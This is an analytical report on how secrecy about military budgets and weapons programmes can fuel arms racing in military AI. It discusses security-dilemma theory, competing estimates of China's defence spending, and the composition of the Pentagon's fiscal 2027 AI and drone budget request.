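# How uncertainty about military budgets and weapons programmes drives arms racing in military AI

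## What rival states know and do not know about each other's forces

Military AI means machine-learning and autonomous systems that armed forces use for weapons, targeting, intelligence, command or cyber operations. The United States, China and Russia are all building it and keep much of the work secret, so each has to estimate what the others have. In April 2026 the New York Times reported that it is unclear which country is furthest ahead (carried by the Indian Express as *Mutually automated destruction*, 2026). Many programmes are still in research and development, and governments classify the budgets. Intelligence officials told the paper that operatives from all three countries watch one another's factory lines, military displays and weapons deals to work out what the others have.

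Scholars of international politics have long argued that guesswork about a rival's forces can push countries into building weapons that neither would have wanted if it had known more about the other. This is plausible, but states also arm because they want something that belongs to another state, or because a domestic defence industry depends on the orders, and in those cases secrecy may matter little.

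Outsiders may not know how much a state spends on its military or what the money goes to (budget opacity). They may also not know which weapons it is developing, how well those weapons work or when they will enter service (programme opacity). A state can publish its true total defence spending and still reveal very little about its weapons programmes.

### Four unknowns

A government looking at a rival's forces wants to know how much the rival spends, what it buys, how well the equipment works, and what the equipment is for.

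Military AI spending can be unclear even when a government publishes its budget. The Pentagon requested more than $13 billion for autonomous systems in its latest budget, but according to the Indian Express article, its total AI spending over the past decade is hard to track because the money is spread across many separate programmes. Some researchers estimate that China spends a comparable amount on military AI, though outside estimates disagree even about the size of its overall military budget.

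States learn about a rival's weapons purchases mostly when the rival chooses to show them or when a factory is big enough to watch. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, Chinese forces displayed several models of drone that could fly autonomously into battle alongside fighter jets. Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme for such aircraft was behind.

It is harder to judge how well the drones work, because a parade shows their airframes but very little about their software. At the Zhuhai air show in 2016, a Chinese supplier flew 67 drones in unison, but the destruction of a missile launcher was shown only in an animated film. The unmanned armed vehicle that Russia was testing in Syria by 2018 lost its signal and missed its targets, faults that a parade would not have revealed. Meserole (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, distinguishes uncertainty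 about how powerful a new technology will be from uncertainty about how an army will use it. In the 1930s every major power knew roughly what radar, aircraft and mechanised artillery could do, but none knew for sure how they would be used in battle until Germany overran Poland and France.

A rival's purpose cannot be counted as weapons can, but its leaders do make speeches about it. Vladimir Putin declared in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", and Xi Jinping in 2024 called technology the "main battleground" of geopolitical competition. These remarks show that both men want to lead, but a government could want that out of fear as easily as greed. The New York Times article nevertheless takes them as proof that the intentions are clear. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the American drone maker Anduril, told the same paper that the United States, China and Russia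 are all building AI arms as a deterrent.

Asking the rival does not help much either, because a government that plans an attack and a government that fears one will both describe their forces as defensive. Even a sincere answer does not stay reliable for long, since leaders change their minds and, as Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, cannot bind their successors. Officials therefore infer purpose from money, equipment and performance, which they can estimate. Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, describes American estimates of Soviet intent in the Cold War as an analysis of capabilities combined with worst-case scenarios of what an adversary could accomplish with them.

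The usual inference is that a state with more weapons than it needs for defence must want them for something else. Neville Chamberlain used it in January 1939, when Mussolini assured him that Hitler's arms programme was defensive. Chamberlain replied that German forces were already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked what Hitler wanted further armaments for. A Japanese spokesman had applied similar reasoning to the United States at the London naval conference of 1930. The Americans would allow Japan 60 per cent of their own strength in heavy cruisers but not 70, and he took the refusal as a sign that they wanted to keep the option of attacking. Jervis, who collected both cases, warns that such inferences are especially likely to be wrong because states underestimate how much they menace others. The inference also depends on knowing how much the rival has and how much would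 be enough for its defence, and an error in either distorts the judgment about its purpose.

### The security dilemma

Fearful states buy threatening weapons, as ambitious states do, so buying them is not reliable evidence of ambition. Herz (1950) gave this problem its name in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. He argued that where groups live side by side with no authority above them, each tries to escape the power of the others by acquiring more of its own. That makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst. The historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same condition in 1951 and called it Hobbesian fear. He thought leaders had no prospect of overcoming the mutual suspicion behind it. Herz disagreed, according to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008).

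Most later writers use Jervis's version of the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, whatever it intended. He contrasts this with life inside a country, where people can put bars on their windows without alarming their neighbours. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that large could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade and colonies.

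A security-seeking state arms only because it fears attack, while a hostile state arms to gain something. Few real governments fit either type exactly. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) concedes that almost every state would improve its position if it could do so with little sacrifice, and he distinguishes the two types by how much sacrifice and danger a state will accept to change things. He calls the distinction rough but usable. Rivals have trouble drawing it, he explains, because the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. He adds that if behaviour alone revealed the motive, states would recognise a security dilemma when they were in one. Intelligence services have to judge a rival's motives before the archives that historians use become available.

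According to the 1978 account, the severity of the security dilemma depends on two features of the weapons. If observers can tell defensive arms from offensive ones, a state that seeks only security can reveal its intentions by buying the defensive kind. If defending is easier than attacking, a state can leave a rival's purchase unanswered without much danger. Opacity starts to do serious damage when attack has the advantage, because states cannot safely wait for unambiguous evidence that a rival is building new weapons, so they act on whatever estimate they have.

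Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, rejects the view that the dilemma comes and goes. He argues that great powers always face it and that it almost invariably makes them compete, whatever the balance between attack and defence. If Rosato is right, two great powers would keep competing even if they could see each other's arsenals clearly, and secrecy could affect only how fast they build and which weapons they choose. Jervis's account leaves much more room for information to change the outcome.

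### Fear and ambition call for opposite policies

*The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes on a 1976 book by Jervis, compares the book's two explanations of how states blunder into conflict. In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes a rival, believing this will improve the rival's behaviour. The rival becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The state decides that it was too mild and threatens or punishes the rival more harshly, and two countries with only minor differences can end up in an intense confrontation or a war. In the deterrence model, the state's mistake is to make a concession. The rival believes that it frightened the state into giving way, so it makes further demands. When the state finally stands firm, the rival assumes the warning is a bluff and goes too far.

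Suppose an intelligence service learns that a rival has doubled its output of autonomous drones. An official who applies the spiral model will suspect that the rival is frightened, perhaps by the official's own country, and will advise restraint or talks. A colleague who thinks in terms of deterrence will see the same evidence as preparation for an attack and advise a matching build-up, since restraint would look like weakness. Much of the Cold War argument between hawks and doves was of this kind, and it depended more on what each camp believed Soviet leaders wanted than on general theories of international relations.

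Jervis gives a historical example of each mistake. At a Senate hearing on the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with Senator Tom Connally that no country had cause to fear the alliance unless it was contemplating aggression. To Jervis, this shows how a state that is sure its own intentions are peaceful takes a rival's fear, in this case the Soviet Union's, as proof of aggressive intent. His example of the opposite mistake is Britain in the 1930s. The British had concluded that conciliation might have prevented the First World War, and they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. That policy would have suited a Germany that was content with the status quo, so guarding against spirals is not necessarily the safer choice.

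The MIT OpenCourseWare notes list conditions under which threats or concessions work better, starting with whether the rival is an aggressor and whether it sees itself as one. A state that knows its own aims are aggressive will assume that others know too, and will read any concession as weakness. This advice is sensible, but following it requires knowing a rival's aims and how it sees them, which satellites cannot show.

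More information would not end every spiral. A related set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes reserves the term "spiral model" for conflicts that feed on misperception, and separates these from "tragic" spirals, which are driven by competition for security. This report uses "spiral" for both kinds, meaning repeated build-ups by states that would each have preferred mutual restraint. Accurate knowledge of a rival's forces and aims could end a misperception. It would help less when a state fears what the rival might want ten years from now, and not at all when each side feels safe only with the larger army. Jervis (2001) uses the term "deep" security dilemma for situations in which mutual security is out of reach even though both sides would settle for it.

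### When a build-up is an arms race

Journalists use "arms race" for almost any military competition, but scholars have tried to define it more strictly. The political scientist Samuel Huntington reserved the term for cases in which two states' military preparations are directly interrelated, in an essay reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 1987). Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, also required "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations", as quoted in Scharre (2021), *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. Under his definition, the growth must come from the rivalry rather than domestic pressures, and the rivals must have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation normal, whereas growth in a race exceeds 10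 per cent and can reach 20 or 25. Other scholars set a different threshold or none, and Scharre thought in 2021 that spending on military AI fell far short of a race.

Wallace used the definition to test whether arms races lead to war. He found that 23 of 28 disputes between states that had been racing became wars, against 3 of 71 other disputes. Paul Diehl recounted in 1983 and found that war had followed only 3 of 13 races and 9 of 73 other disputes, a difference too small to establish a relationship. Later studies using several data sets found that races are associated with escalation, but much less strongly than Wallace thought.

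The definition is especially hard to apply to secretive states. An analyst needs reliable growth rates for both sides, which opaque budgets don't provide, and must also know that the rivalry caused the growth. Two states could be in an arms race by this definition without outsiders being able to show it.

Opacity is said to drive arms racing between two states, A and B, through the following chain of events.

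1. A hides part of what it spends, or part of what it is developing.
2. B estimates the hidden part from what it can see, such as factories, parades and arms sales.
3. B forms a belief about A's purpose, using the estimate.
4. B changes its own forces because of that belief, with more money, a new programme or an earlier date for fielding a weapon.
5. A, which cannot see all of B's forces either, has to estimate the change and decide what it means.

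Each step can fail. B may estimate accurately despite the secrecy, or decide that A is only frightened. B might also have built the weapon anyway, which is the hardest possibility to rule out because the build-up looks the same from outside. Blaming opacity requires showing that B would have built less, or built later, if it had known more about A. If A really is hostile, knowing more might have led B to build more.

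The fifth step makes the process reciprocal. A defence ministry that overestimates a rival's arsenal can make that arsenal grow, because the ministry's response becomes new evidence for the rival. When the rival arms in reply, the ministry takes the new weapons as confirmation of its original estimate. Jervis (2001) finds something close to this in Cold War Europe. He sees no reason to think that Soviet leaders seriously contemplated an unprovoked all-out attack after 1950, yet they kept a very large army there in an offensive posture, and Western governments had to assume the worst. The United States developed larger nuclear forces and more ways of using them, which were bound to threaten the Soviet Union in turn.

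When rival states respond to each other's weapons purchases, the build-up need not grow without limit. Jervis observes that where defence has the advantage, each side can restore its security by adding less than the other side added, so the responses shrink and the build-up settles. A hypothetical example shows how overestimating a rival's purchases can prevent this. If each state spends 60 cents in response to every dollar of new weapons on the other side, an initial purchase of $10 billion leads to responses of $6 billion, $3.6 billion and so on, for a combined total of $25 billion. If each state overestimates the other's additions by half, it spends 90 cents in response to every real dollar, and the total rises to $100 billion. If each state believes the additions are twice their real size, it spends $1.20 in response to every real dollar and the total grows without limit, even though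 neither state has become more hostile or more easily alarmed.

Conversely, states that underestimate each other will spend less than they would with full knowledge, so uncertainty alone does not produce a race in this simple model. For uncertainty to cause a race, states must tend to overestimate each other, or governments must respond to the high end of the range of estimates instead of the middle.

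## How outsiders estimate a hidden military budget

China is a good test of whether states tend to overestimate each other, because outsiders have been estimating its military budget for decades. The Chinese government announces a defence budget every March. Analysts add the military spending that the announced budget leaves out (off-budget spending) and convert the total from yuan into dollars. Their choices about what to add and how to convert it can triple the estimate.

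The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, collects the best-known estimates of China's military spending in *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, a web feature first published in 2015 and updated in September 2026. It includes estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London, and the Pentagon. Much of the recent argument, however, is about two estimates published in 2024. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, estimated that China spent $711 billion in 2022, and the magazine National Review explained her method in *China's Hidden Military Spending*. In *Estimating China's Defense Spending*, Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024) put the figure for 2024 at $471 billion and argued that estimates near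 $700 billion rest on mistakes.

| Source | Year covered | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | 2025 | About $246.5 billion (1.78 trillion yuan) | Published budget at the market exchange rate |
| Chinese government | 2026 | $276.7 billion (1.91 trillion yuan) | Published budget at the market exchange rate |
| SIPRI | 2025 | $335.5 billion | Published budget plus estimated off-budget items |
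| IISS | 2025 | $341 billion | Published budget plus estimated off-budget items |
| Pentagon | Report of December 2025 | 32 to 63 per cent above the official budget | A range instead of a single figure |
| Fravel and colleagues | 2024 | $471 billion | Off-budget items, then separate conversion rates for personnel, operations and equipment |
| Eaglen | 2022 | $711 billion | Off-budget items, purchasing power and an adjustment for low military wages |

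The year of each estimate matters because China has raised its budget by 7 or 8 per cent annually since 2016, according to *China boosts military spending with eyes on US, Taiwan* (Ehret, 2026). But growth can't explain why Eaglen's estimate is so far above the others, because it is the oldest in the table.

### The published budget

Even the official budget's value in dollars depends on the exchange rate used. CSIS converts the 2025 budget into $244.8 billion at the rate on the day of the announcement and $250.3 billion at the average rate for the year, and uses $246.5 billion elsewhere on the same page. The 2026 budget was 7 per cent larger in yuan but 13 per cent larger in dollars at the rate on each announcement day, because the yuan had strengthened. An analyst who applied Wallace's 10 per cent threshold to the dollar increase could wrongly identify an arms race, because part of that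 increase came from the change in the exchange rate.

China publishes little about what its military budget buys. It divides spending into three categories: personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. Its reports to the United Nations with this breakdown are available for only eight of the years since 2006. The three shares were roughly equal in the mid-2000s. Equipment had reached 42.4 per cent of spending by 2024, but the breakdown does not separate ships from missiles or drones.

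The official figure also includes some costs that many other countries put in other budgets. According to CSIS, the defence budget pays for disaster relief, for which civilian agencies are supposed to reimburse it, and for the offices, assistants and special hospital access of retired senior officers. An analyst who adds missing items without subtracting these will slightly overestimate military spending.

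Outsiders once thought China's official budget understated its military spending by a much larger proportion. The Pentagon suggested in 2002 that actual spending might be four times the announced budget or more. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *You're Right, China Has Cooked the Books* that IISS estimated spending at $62.5 billion when the official figure was $25 billion. By 2025, the official budget had grown almost tenfold in dollars, while the IISS estimate had grown about 5.5-fold. Beijing may have moved hidden spending into the published budget, which would make its military spending appear to grow faster than it did. The early estimates may also have been too high, or IISS may have changed its method.

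The Pentagon's range has also narrowed recently. In December 2024 it estimated that China's actual military spending was 40 to 90 per cent above the official budget, or between $330 billion and $450 billion (Bertuca, 2024, *DOD estimates actual Chinese military spending between $330B and $450B*). A year later the top of the range was 63 per cent. On an official budget of about $230 billion, that change lowers the upper estimate by about $62 billion, more than the record $58 billion defence budget Japan approved at the end of 2025.

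### Adding off-budget items

According to CSIS, China's official military budget leaves out some military research and development, parts of the space programme, mobilisation funds, the running costs of provincial bases, recruitment bonuses for college students, and income from surplus food that units sell. The budget also omits the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that handles internal security but answers to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The central government's published budget for this force was 178.8 billion yuan in 2025, but many analysts think it costs much more.

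Fravel and colleagues add 726 billion yuan of off-budget spending, about 30 per cent of their total, to the official 2024 budget of 1.67 trillion. The largest additions are military pensions and family support (267 billion yuan), research and development (251 billion) and the People's Armed Police (184 billion). The additions for the coast guard and military construction are much smaller.

Some of these amounts come from other Chinese government accounts. Where Beijing publishes no figure, Fravel and colleagues extrapolate from past spending, growth trends and the usual ratio of off-budget items to the official budget. In an appendix, they explain that they assumed military construction grew by 7.2 per cent in 2024, the same rate as the official budget. This is reasonable, but it assumes that hidden spending rises and falls with published spending. If Beijing doubled its secret weapons research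 while the published budget rose at its normal pace, the method would probably miss the increase.

The SIPRI and IISS estimates of China's military spending for 2025 differ by less than 2 per cent, but estimates of this kind aren't fully independent. They start from the same official budget and draw on many of the same Chinese documents, and the Fravel team checked several of its own items against SIPRI. The agreement between SIPRI and IISS shows that the published evidence supports a figure in this region, but it can't rule out a large programme that appears in no published source.

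Comparing Chinese and American budgets adds another problem, because the United States also pays for defence outside the Pentagon. The Department of Veterans Affairs looks after former soldiers, and the Coast Guard belongs to the Department of Homeland Security. The Fravel team criticises high estimates for adding such items only on the Chinese side. Its clearest example is *China's Defense Budget in Context*, a 2020 study by Frederico Bartels for the conservative Heritage Foundation. Bartels removed research and development from the American budget but added it to the Chinese total before comparing the two. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2023 would have made a similar imbalance official. It would have required analysts to count China's dual-use programmes (those that serve both civilian and military purposes) and defence-related spending by its state-owned companies, with no equivalent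 for American industry.

The ratio of Chinese to American military spending depends heavily on which American items are counted. China's $471 billion is 57 per cent of the Pentagon's regular 2024 budget of $825 billion. When Fravel and colleagues count comparable items, the American total rises to between $1,229 billion and $1,319 billion, depending on how much of Homeland Security they include, and China's spending falls to between 36 and 38 per cent of that total.

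Their own comparison, however, includes $369 billion for Veterans Affairs in the American total, and much of that money pays for the consequences of past wars rather than strength in a future one. Excluding veterans' spending on the American side and pensions and family support on the Chinese side, China spends about 46 per cent as much as the United States. A planner who cares about fighting power might prefer that figure, though it is still far from parity.

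### Converting yuan into dollars

Rice, concrete and labour are cheaper in China than in the United States, so a yuan buys more in China than its dollar equivalent at market exchange rates buys in the United States. Purchasing power parity (PPP) rates account for this by converting currencies according to what each buys at home. Analysts have good reason to use PPP when estimating how large a force China can afford, but their estimate depends heavily on which goods they compare.

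In 2017, the year of the World Bank price survey that the Fravel team used, a dollar traded for 6.8 yuan. Across the whole economy, 4.2 yuan bought as much in China as a dollar bought in the United States. For machinery and equipment it took 9.3 yuan, so these goods cost more in China than the market rate implied. Chinese military spending of 100 billion yuan on equipment would be worth $14.7 billion at the market rate, $23.8 billion at the economy-wide PPP and $10.8 billion at the equipment PPP. Analysts who agree on how many yuan China spent can therefore publish dollar figures that differ by a factor of two.

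The range is wider for wages. Peter Robertson, an economist at the University of Western Australia, calculated a separate exchange rate for military labour in 2019 and got 1.2 yuan to the dollar. He argued that comparisons at market rates miss the advantage of low wages, which let a country employ more people in uniform for the same money. Fravel and colleagues object that he derived the rate from the share of wages in national income, adjusted for education and skill, but left out productivity. They compared actual pay instead. A newly promoted American army sergeant earned about $2,730 a month and a Chinese soldier of equivalent rank about 7,300 yuan, which gives a rate of 2.7. At Robertson's rate, 100 billion yuan of wages is worth $83.3 billion, and at the Fravel team's rate, $37 billion.

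The sergeants' pay also provides a rough test of Robertson's figure. At 1.2 yuan to the dollar, the Chinese sergeant earns about $6,080 a month, more than twice the American sergeant's pay. That seems too high, especially as American sergeants do work that the Chinese army gives to officers. But the pay of a single rank is weak evidence for an entire army, and the right rate for conscripts could be quite different.

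Eaglen divided China's official 2022 budget of $229 billion into $68 billion for personnel, $76 billion for training and maintenance and $85 billion for equipment, using the proportions in Beijing's 2020 report to the UN. She then adjusted personnel spending for labour costs and the other two categories for purchasing power. With two of the rates discussed above, Robertson's wage rate for personnel and the economy-wide PPP for the rest, the $229 billion becomes about $646 billion before any off-budget items. Using the Fravel team's wage rate instead gives $432 billion, and converting equipment at its own PPP as well lowers the total to $357 billion. These sums do not reproduce either side's exact calculation, but they show that the rate for soldiers' pay alone can change the total by more than $200 billion.

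Eaglen's supporters could reply that her estimate is meant to be approximate. *Keeping an Eye on the Long Game*, a post by CDR Salamander on a naval affairs blog, quotes a passage, apparently from her report, that calls the result "only a rough estimate" of buying power. According to the same passage, buying power explains how China can sustain its build-up while appearing to spend much less than the United States. But John Culver, a retired CIA analyst who estimated Chinese military spending for 30 years, told Newsweek in *'True Size' of China's Military Budget Could Match US Spending* that a customer who wants the biggest possible number can get it with "sketchy PPP magic".

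The equipment rate is harder to settle than the wage rate. The World Bank found in 2005, 2011 and 2017 that China pays more for machinery than the market exchange rate implies, which seems odd for the world's largest manufacturer. Fravel and colleagues explain that Chinese factories depend on imported machine tools and components, and that developing a domestic substitute for a foreign jet engine means paying for failed projects and short production runs. They make the same point about Chinese AI, which relies on imported advanced chips.

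The equipment PPP, which is based on surveyed machinery prices, may undervalue Chinese warships even if it is about right for jet engines. Much of a warship's cost is steel and shipyard labour, which China can buy cheaply at home. China does not publish what its navy pays for a destroyer, and without such prices nobody can work out a proper rate for weapons.

Off-budget spending raises the Fravel team's 2024 figure for China from the announced $232 billion to $333 billion, and adjusting for lower prices in China using purchasing power parity (PPP) adds another $138 billion. More than half of the difference between the announced budget and the team's $471 billion estimate therefore comes from the price adjustment rather than from spending left out of the published budget. The team used newer World Bank price data in *China's Defense Spending* (2024), on the website War on the Rocks, which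 raised its estimate only to $474 billion.

Adjusting for PPP also raises estimates of what America's allies spend. Newswav's *America's Allies Now Outspend the US in Defense Purchasing Power* reports a 2026 calculation by The Economist that the United States' NATO and Asian allies together spend 11 per cent more than it does, after adjusting for military purchasing power. A comparison that applies PPP to China but ignores Japan and Europe is misleading about the balance in a war that those allies might join.

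### Checking the total against the weapons

Analysts can check a spending estimate against the weapons a country has. Fravel and colleagues argue that a country spending nearly $700 billion a year should have more modern fighters, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers than China has, and more naval tonnage. This is evidence against the highest estimates, but weaker evidence than they suggest, because a fleet is the product of several decades of spending, and the United States spent far more than China for most of them. China could match American spending for several years and still have the smaller fleet, so the rate at which its factories deliver new weapons is better evidence of its current spending.

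In December 2026, the Long Term Strategy Group, a defence consultancy in Washington, estimated that China spent $158 billion on military procurement in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon. The group gave its report exclusively to CBS News, which described it in *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. According to Noude (2026), in *La Chine dépense plus que les États-Unis en achats d'armements*, the group dates the Chinese lead to 2022. Jackie Deal, the group's founder, points to satellite images of a Chengdu Aircraft Corporation site that grew between 2019 and 2024, probably to mass-produce the J-20 stealth fighter.

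The images are evidence that China can build more fighters, but they do not show what the fighters cost. Other researchers have criticised the group's use of PPP. Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, accuses the group of exaggerating the threat. Noude does not give the conversion rate, but China's own figures allow a rough check. If equipment took 42.4 per cent of the official 2024 budget, China spent about 708 billion yuan on it. That is $98 billion at the market rate, $76 billion at the 2017 equipment PPP and $169 billion at the economy-wide PPP.

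The group's figure of $158 billion is close to what an economy-wide conversion would produce. Large purchases outside China's official budget could also explain the figure, and the Chinese category of equipment may not match American procurement exactly. China's estimated $6 billion lead is much smaller than the uncertainty in the conversion, so the estimate is better evidence that China now buys weapons on a scale approaching America's than that it buys more.

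American officials have tended to repeat the higher figures. General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, told Congress in 2021 that the Russian and Chinese budgets together exceeded the American one "if all the cards are put on the table". In 2023, Senator Dan Sullivan put Chinese spending at probably close to $700 billion. In December 2026, while pressing Congress for a $1.5 trillion defence budget, President Trump claimed that China spends more than $4 trillion on its military, including subsidies. He gave no basis for the number, which is about twelve times SIPRI's estimate of Chinese spending for 2025, as the Lebanese news site Lebanon24 noted in *ترامب يطالب الكونغرس بإقرار 1.5 تريليون دولار للإنفاق العسكري*.

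These statements are evidence that high estimates circulate more widely than careful ones, at least among people arguing for a larger budget. They do not establish that American planners believe the high estimates, and the Pentagon's range is far lower. *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget*, published by the Heritage Foundation, reports that advocates of a smaller American budget during the Cold War preferred low estimates of Soviet spending.

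### American and Russian spending seen from outside

A Chinese analyst who wants to know what the United States spends on its military has to make the same adjustments. Adding veterans' and homeland security spending to the Pentagon's $825 billion for 2024 raises the total by 49 to 60 per cent, which is within the Pentagon's estimated range for how far China's actual spending exceeds its announced budget. Including nuclear warheads would raise it further, since the Department of Energy pays for most of the work on them. The important difference is that the United States publishes these accounts, so the analyst can look them up.

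Fravel and colleagues excluded intelligence spending, and space programmes outside the military budget, from both countries' totals because secrecy makes them hard to estimate. Their American figure of up to $1.3 trillion is therefore incomplete, and Beijing and Washington each have to guess what the other spends on these classified programmes.

Cautious officials in Washington and Beijing would prefer different exchange rates. An American official who fears underestimating China will use PPP, which puts Chinese spending in 2024 at $471 billion and the broadest US total at 2.8 times that. A Chinese official who fears underestimating the United States will use the market rate, which puts Chinese spending at $333 billion and the same US total at four times that. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but each official has chosen the method that makes his own country look weaker. This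 is one way two states could overestimate each other at once, as the spiral described earlier requires.

However, Chinese commentary on American spending can focus on visible military power rather than secrecy. Song Zhongping, a military commentator and former instructor in the Chinese army, told AFP in March 2026 that China would face coercion by the United States and others if it lacked strong forces, as Ehret reported. If officials in Beijing share Song's view, publishing the classified part of the American budget would do little to reassure them and might alarm them more.

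Russia classifies part of its military budget too, and its total depends even more than China's on the choice of exchange rate. IISS calculated that Russia spent 13.1 trillion roubles in 2024, according to The Moscow Times (2025). That was $145.9 billion at the market rate and $462 billion at PPP, slightly more than the $457 billion that the European Union and Britain spent together. PPP is better for estimating how many shells and soldiers Russia can pay for at home, and the market rate is better for estimating how much imported electronics it can afford.

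### What an exact total would leave out

Even if Beijing opened its accounts and economists agreed on a conversion rate, outsiders would not know what the money had bought. The share of China's military budget that goes to equipment rose from about a third in the mid-2000s to 42.4 per cent in 2024. In a budget of constant size, that shift alone would raise weapons purchases by more than a quarter, and anyone tracking only the total would miss the increase.

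Spending also doesn't measure how well forces would fight. In *Peace Disease*, a study for CSIS, Byman (2026) judges that the Chinese military probably has serious weaknesses in undersea warfare, in operations that combine several services, and in letting junior commanders act on their own judgement. Ma (2026), reporting on the study in *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons*, writes that China has not fought a major war since its border conflict with Vietnam almost 50 years ago, when it performed relatively poorly. Byman also lists corruption, which can make even accurate accounts misleading, because money stolen from a missile programme still appears as missile spending.

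Geography affects what a given sum is worth. The United States divides its forces among Europe, the Middle East and Asia. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), describes China's military as currently focused on the chain of islands from Japan to the Malay Peninsula. China could therefore spend half as much as the United States and still have the stronger force near Taiwan on the first day of a war. Whether China's budget is estimated at 36 or 90 per cent of America's, the figure alone cannot establish which country is stronger there.

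Outsiders also learn little from a total about what the money is for. The same 2 trillion yuan could pay for air defences along the coast or for landing ships. To judge its purpose, a rival would need to know about individual programmes, including whether the software in a new drone could find a target on its own.

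## Why military AI is harder to count than ships or missiles

Analysts have less information about what a country spends on military AI than about its whole defence budget. China publishes no figure for military AI spending. The United States publishes detailed budget documents every year, but the military AI total for fiscal 2027 can be $2 billion or $133 billion, depending on what counts as AI.

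### The American budget request

The Pentagon first gave AI and autonomy their own budget line in its request for fiscal 2026, the year that began in October 2025. It asked for $13.4 billion, of which about $9.4 billion was for uncrewed and remotely operated aircraft, so the line mostly measured spending on drones. Some of those aircraft use very little AI, while software that sorts intelligence reports on a server could fall outside the line.

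The Pentagon (renamed the Department of War by the Trump administration) included two much larger figures in its fiscal 2027 request, presented in April 2026. It asked for $58.5 billion for AI and command systems and $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office that tests drones and the software for coordinating them. DAWG had received $225.9 million the year before, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, so the request was about 240 times as large.

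Most of the DAWG money would not pay for AI. All but $1 billion of it is for the Drone Dominance initiative, which the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides into five parts. The largest, $16.9 billion, would buy uncrewed systems. Another $14.4 billion is for defending against other countries' drones, $13.5 billion for logistics sites and containers, and $4.3 billion for training people and supporting units. The software and controls that let autonomous systems work together would get $4.5 billion, or 8 per cent.

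The second figure, $58.5 billion, is closer to AI, although $46 billion of it would pay for computing infrastructure (buildings and computers), according to the Department of War's *Overview* (2026). The Pentagon wants another $6.8 billion to build AI into its platforms and systems, and $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, which help commanders find targets and assign weapons to them. Research on AI techniques would get $2.2 billion. These four items leave about $1.2 billion unexplained.

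Anyone adding up the published totals would count a lot of money twice. The same document gives totals of $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems and $20.6 billion for defences against drones. Drone Dominance accounts for $39.2 billion of the first and $14.4 billion of the second, and it also makes up nearly all of the DAWG request. All four totals add up to about $188 billion, or about $133 billion without the double counting.

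| What the analyst counts | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|
| Research on AI techniques | $2.2 billion |
| The above, plus building AI into platforms and systems | $9.0 billion |
| The above, plus Maven and the Joint Fires Network | $11.3 billion |
| Everything under AI and command systems, including computing infrastructure | $58.5 billion |
| The above, plus autonomous and remotely operated systems | $112.5 billion |
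| The above, plus defences against drones | $133.1 billion |

The last two rows assume that no project appears under both AI and drones. The published documents do not show whether that is true, and an AI pilot for a drone could reasonably go under either heading.

The growth rate is just as uncertain. The closest match to the $13.4 billion line of 2026 is probably the $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, which would mean the request quadrupled in a year. Without the Drone Dominance money, the 2027 figure is $14.8 billion, an increase of about 10 per cent. The Newsmax article *Trump's $1.5 Trillion Defense Budget Includes $750 Billion for Ships, Jets* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also created a new budget category for 2027, "presidential priorities", which covers missile defence, drones, AI and the defence industry. New categories make spending harder to follow from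 year to year, even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

The Pentagon's own documents sometimes use the same figure for different things. The Department of War's slides, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), list $20.6 billion for "other" autonomous systems beyond Drone Dominance. The longer overview gives $20.6 billion as the total for defences against drones, most of which is part of Drone Dominance. The slides' figure and the $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance add up to the "over $74 billion" for drones that the Pentagon advertised, and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) gives a similar total. An analyst who used the overview's $20.6 billion instead would get the same sum, but would count $14.4 billion twice and leave out other drones worth about as much.

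Sources give three different figures for computing infrastructure. The overview lists $46 billion for what it calls a sovereign AI Arsenal. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports $29.5 billion for the "AI Arsenal initiative". Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports $4.2 billion in the table of equipment purchases, with nothing in the two previous years. The last figure is probably smaller because that table covers only procurement, and the Pentagon can pay for computers out of other accounts. The $29.5 billion and $46 billion figures may differ because the AI Arsenal is one part of a larger programme.

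Budget accounts used to give a rough idea of how soon a weapon would enter service, because research money came years before procurement money. But the Pentagon requested DAWG's $54.6 billion as research and development funds, while officials said the vast bulk would go to applying existing technology. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helps plan the budget, told reporters that the Pentagon can buy items with research money, though typically not in large lots of one thing. A foreign analyst who saw $54.6 billion for research could conclude that the drones were years away, when many might already be on sale.

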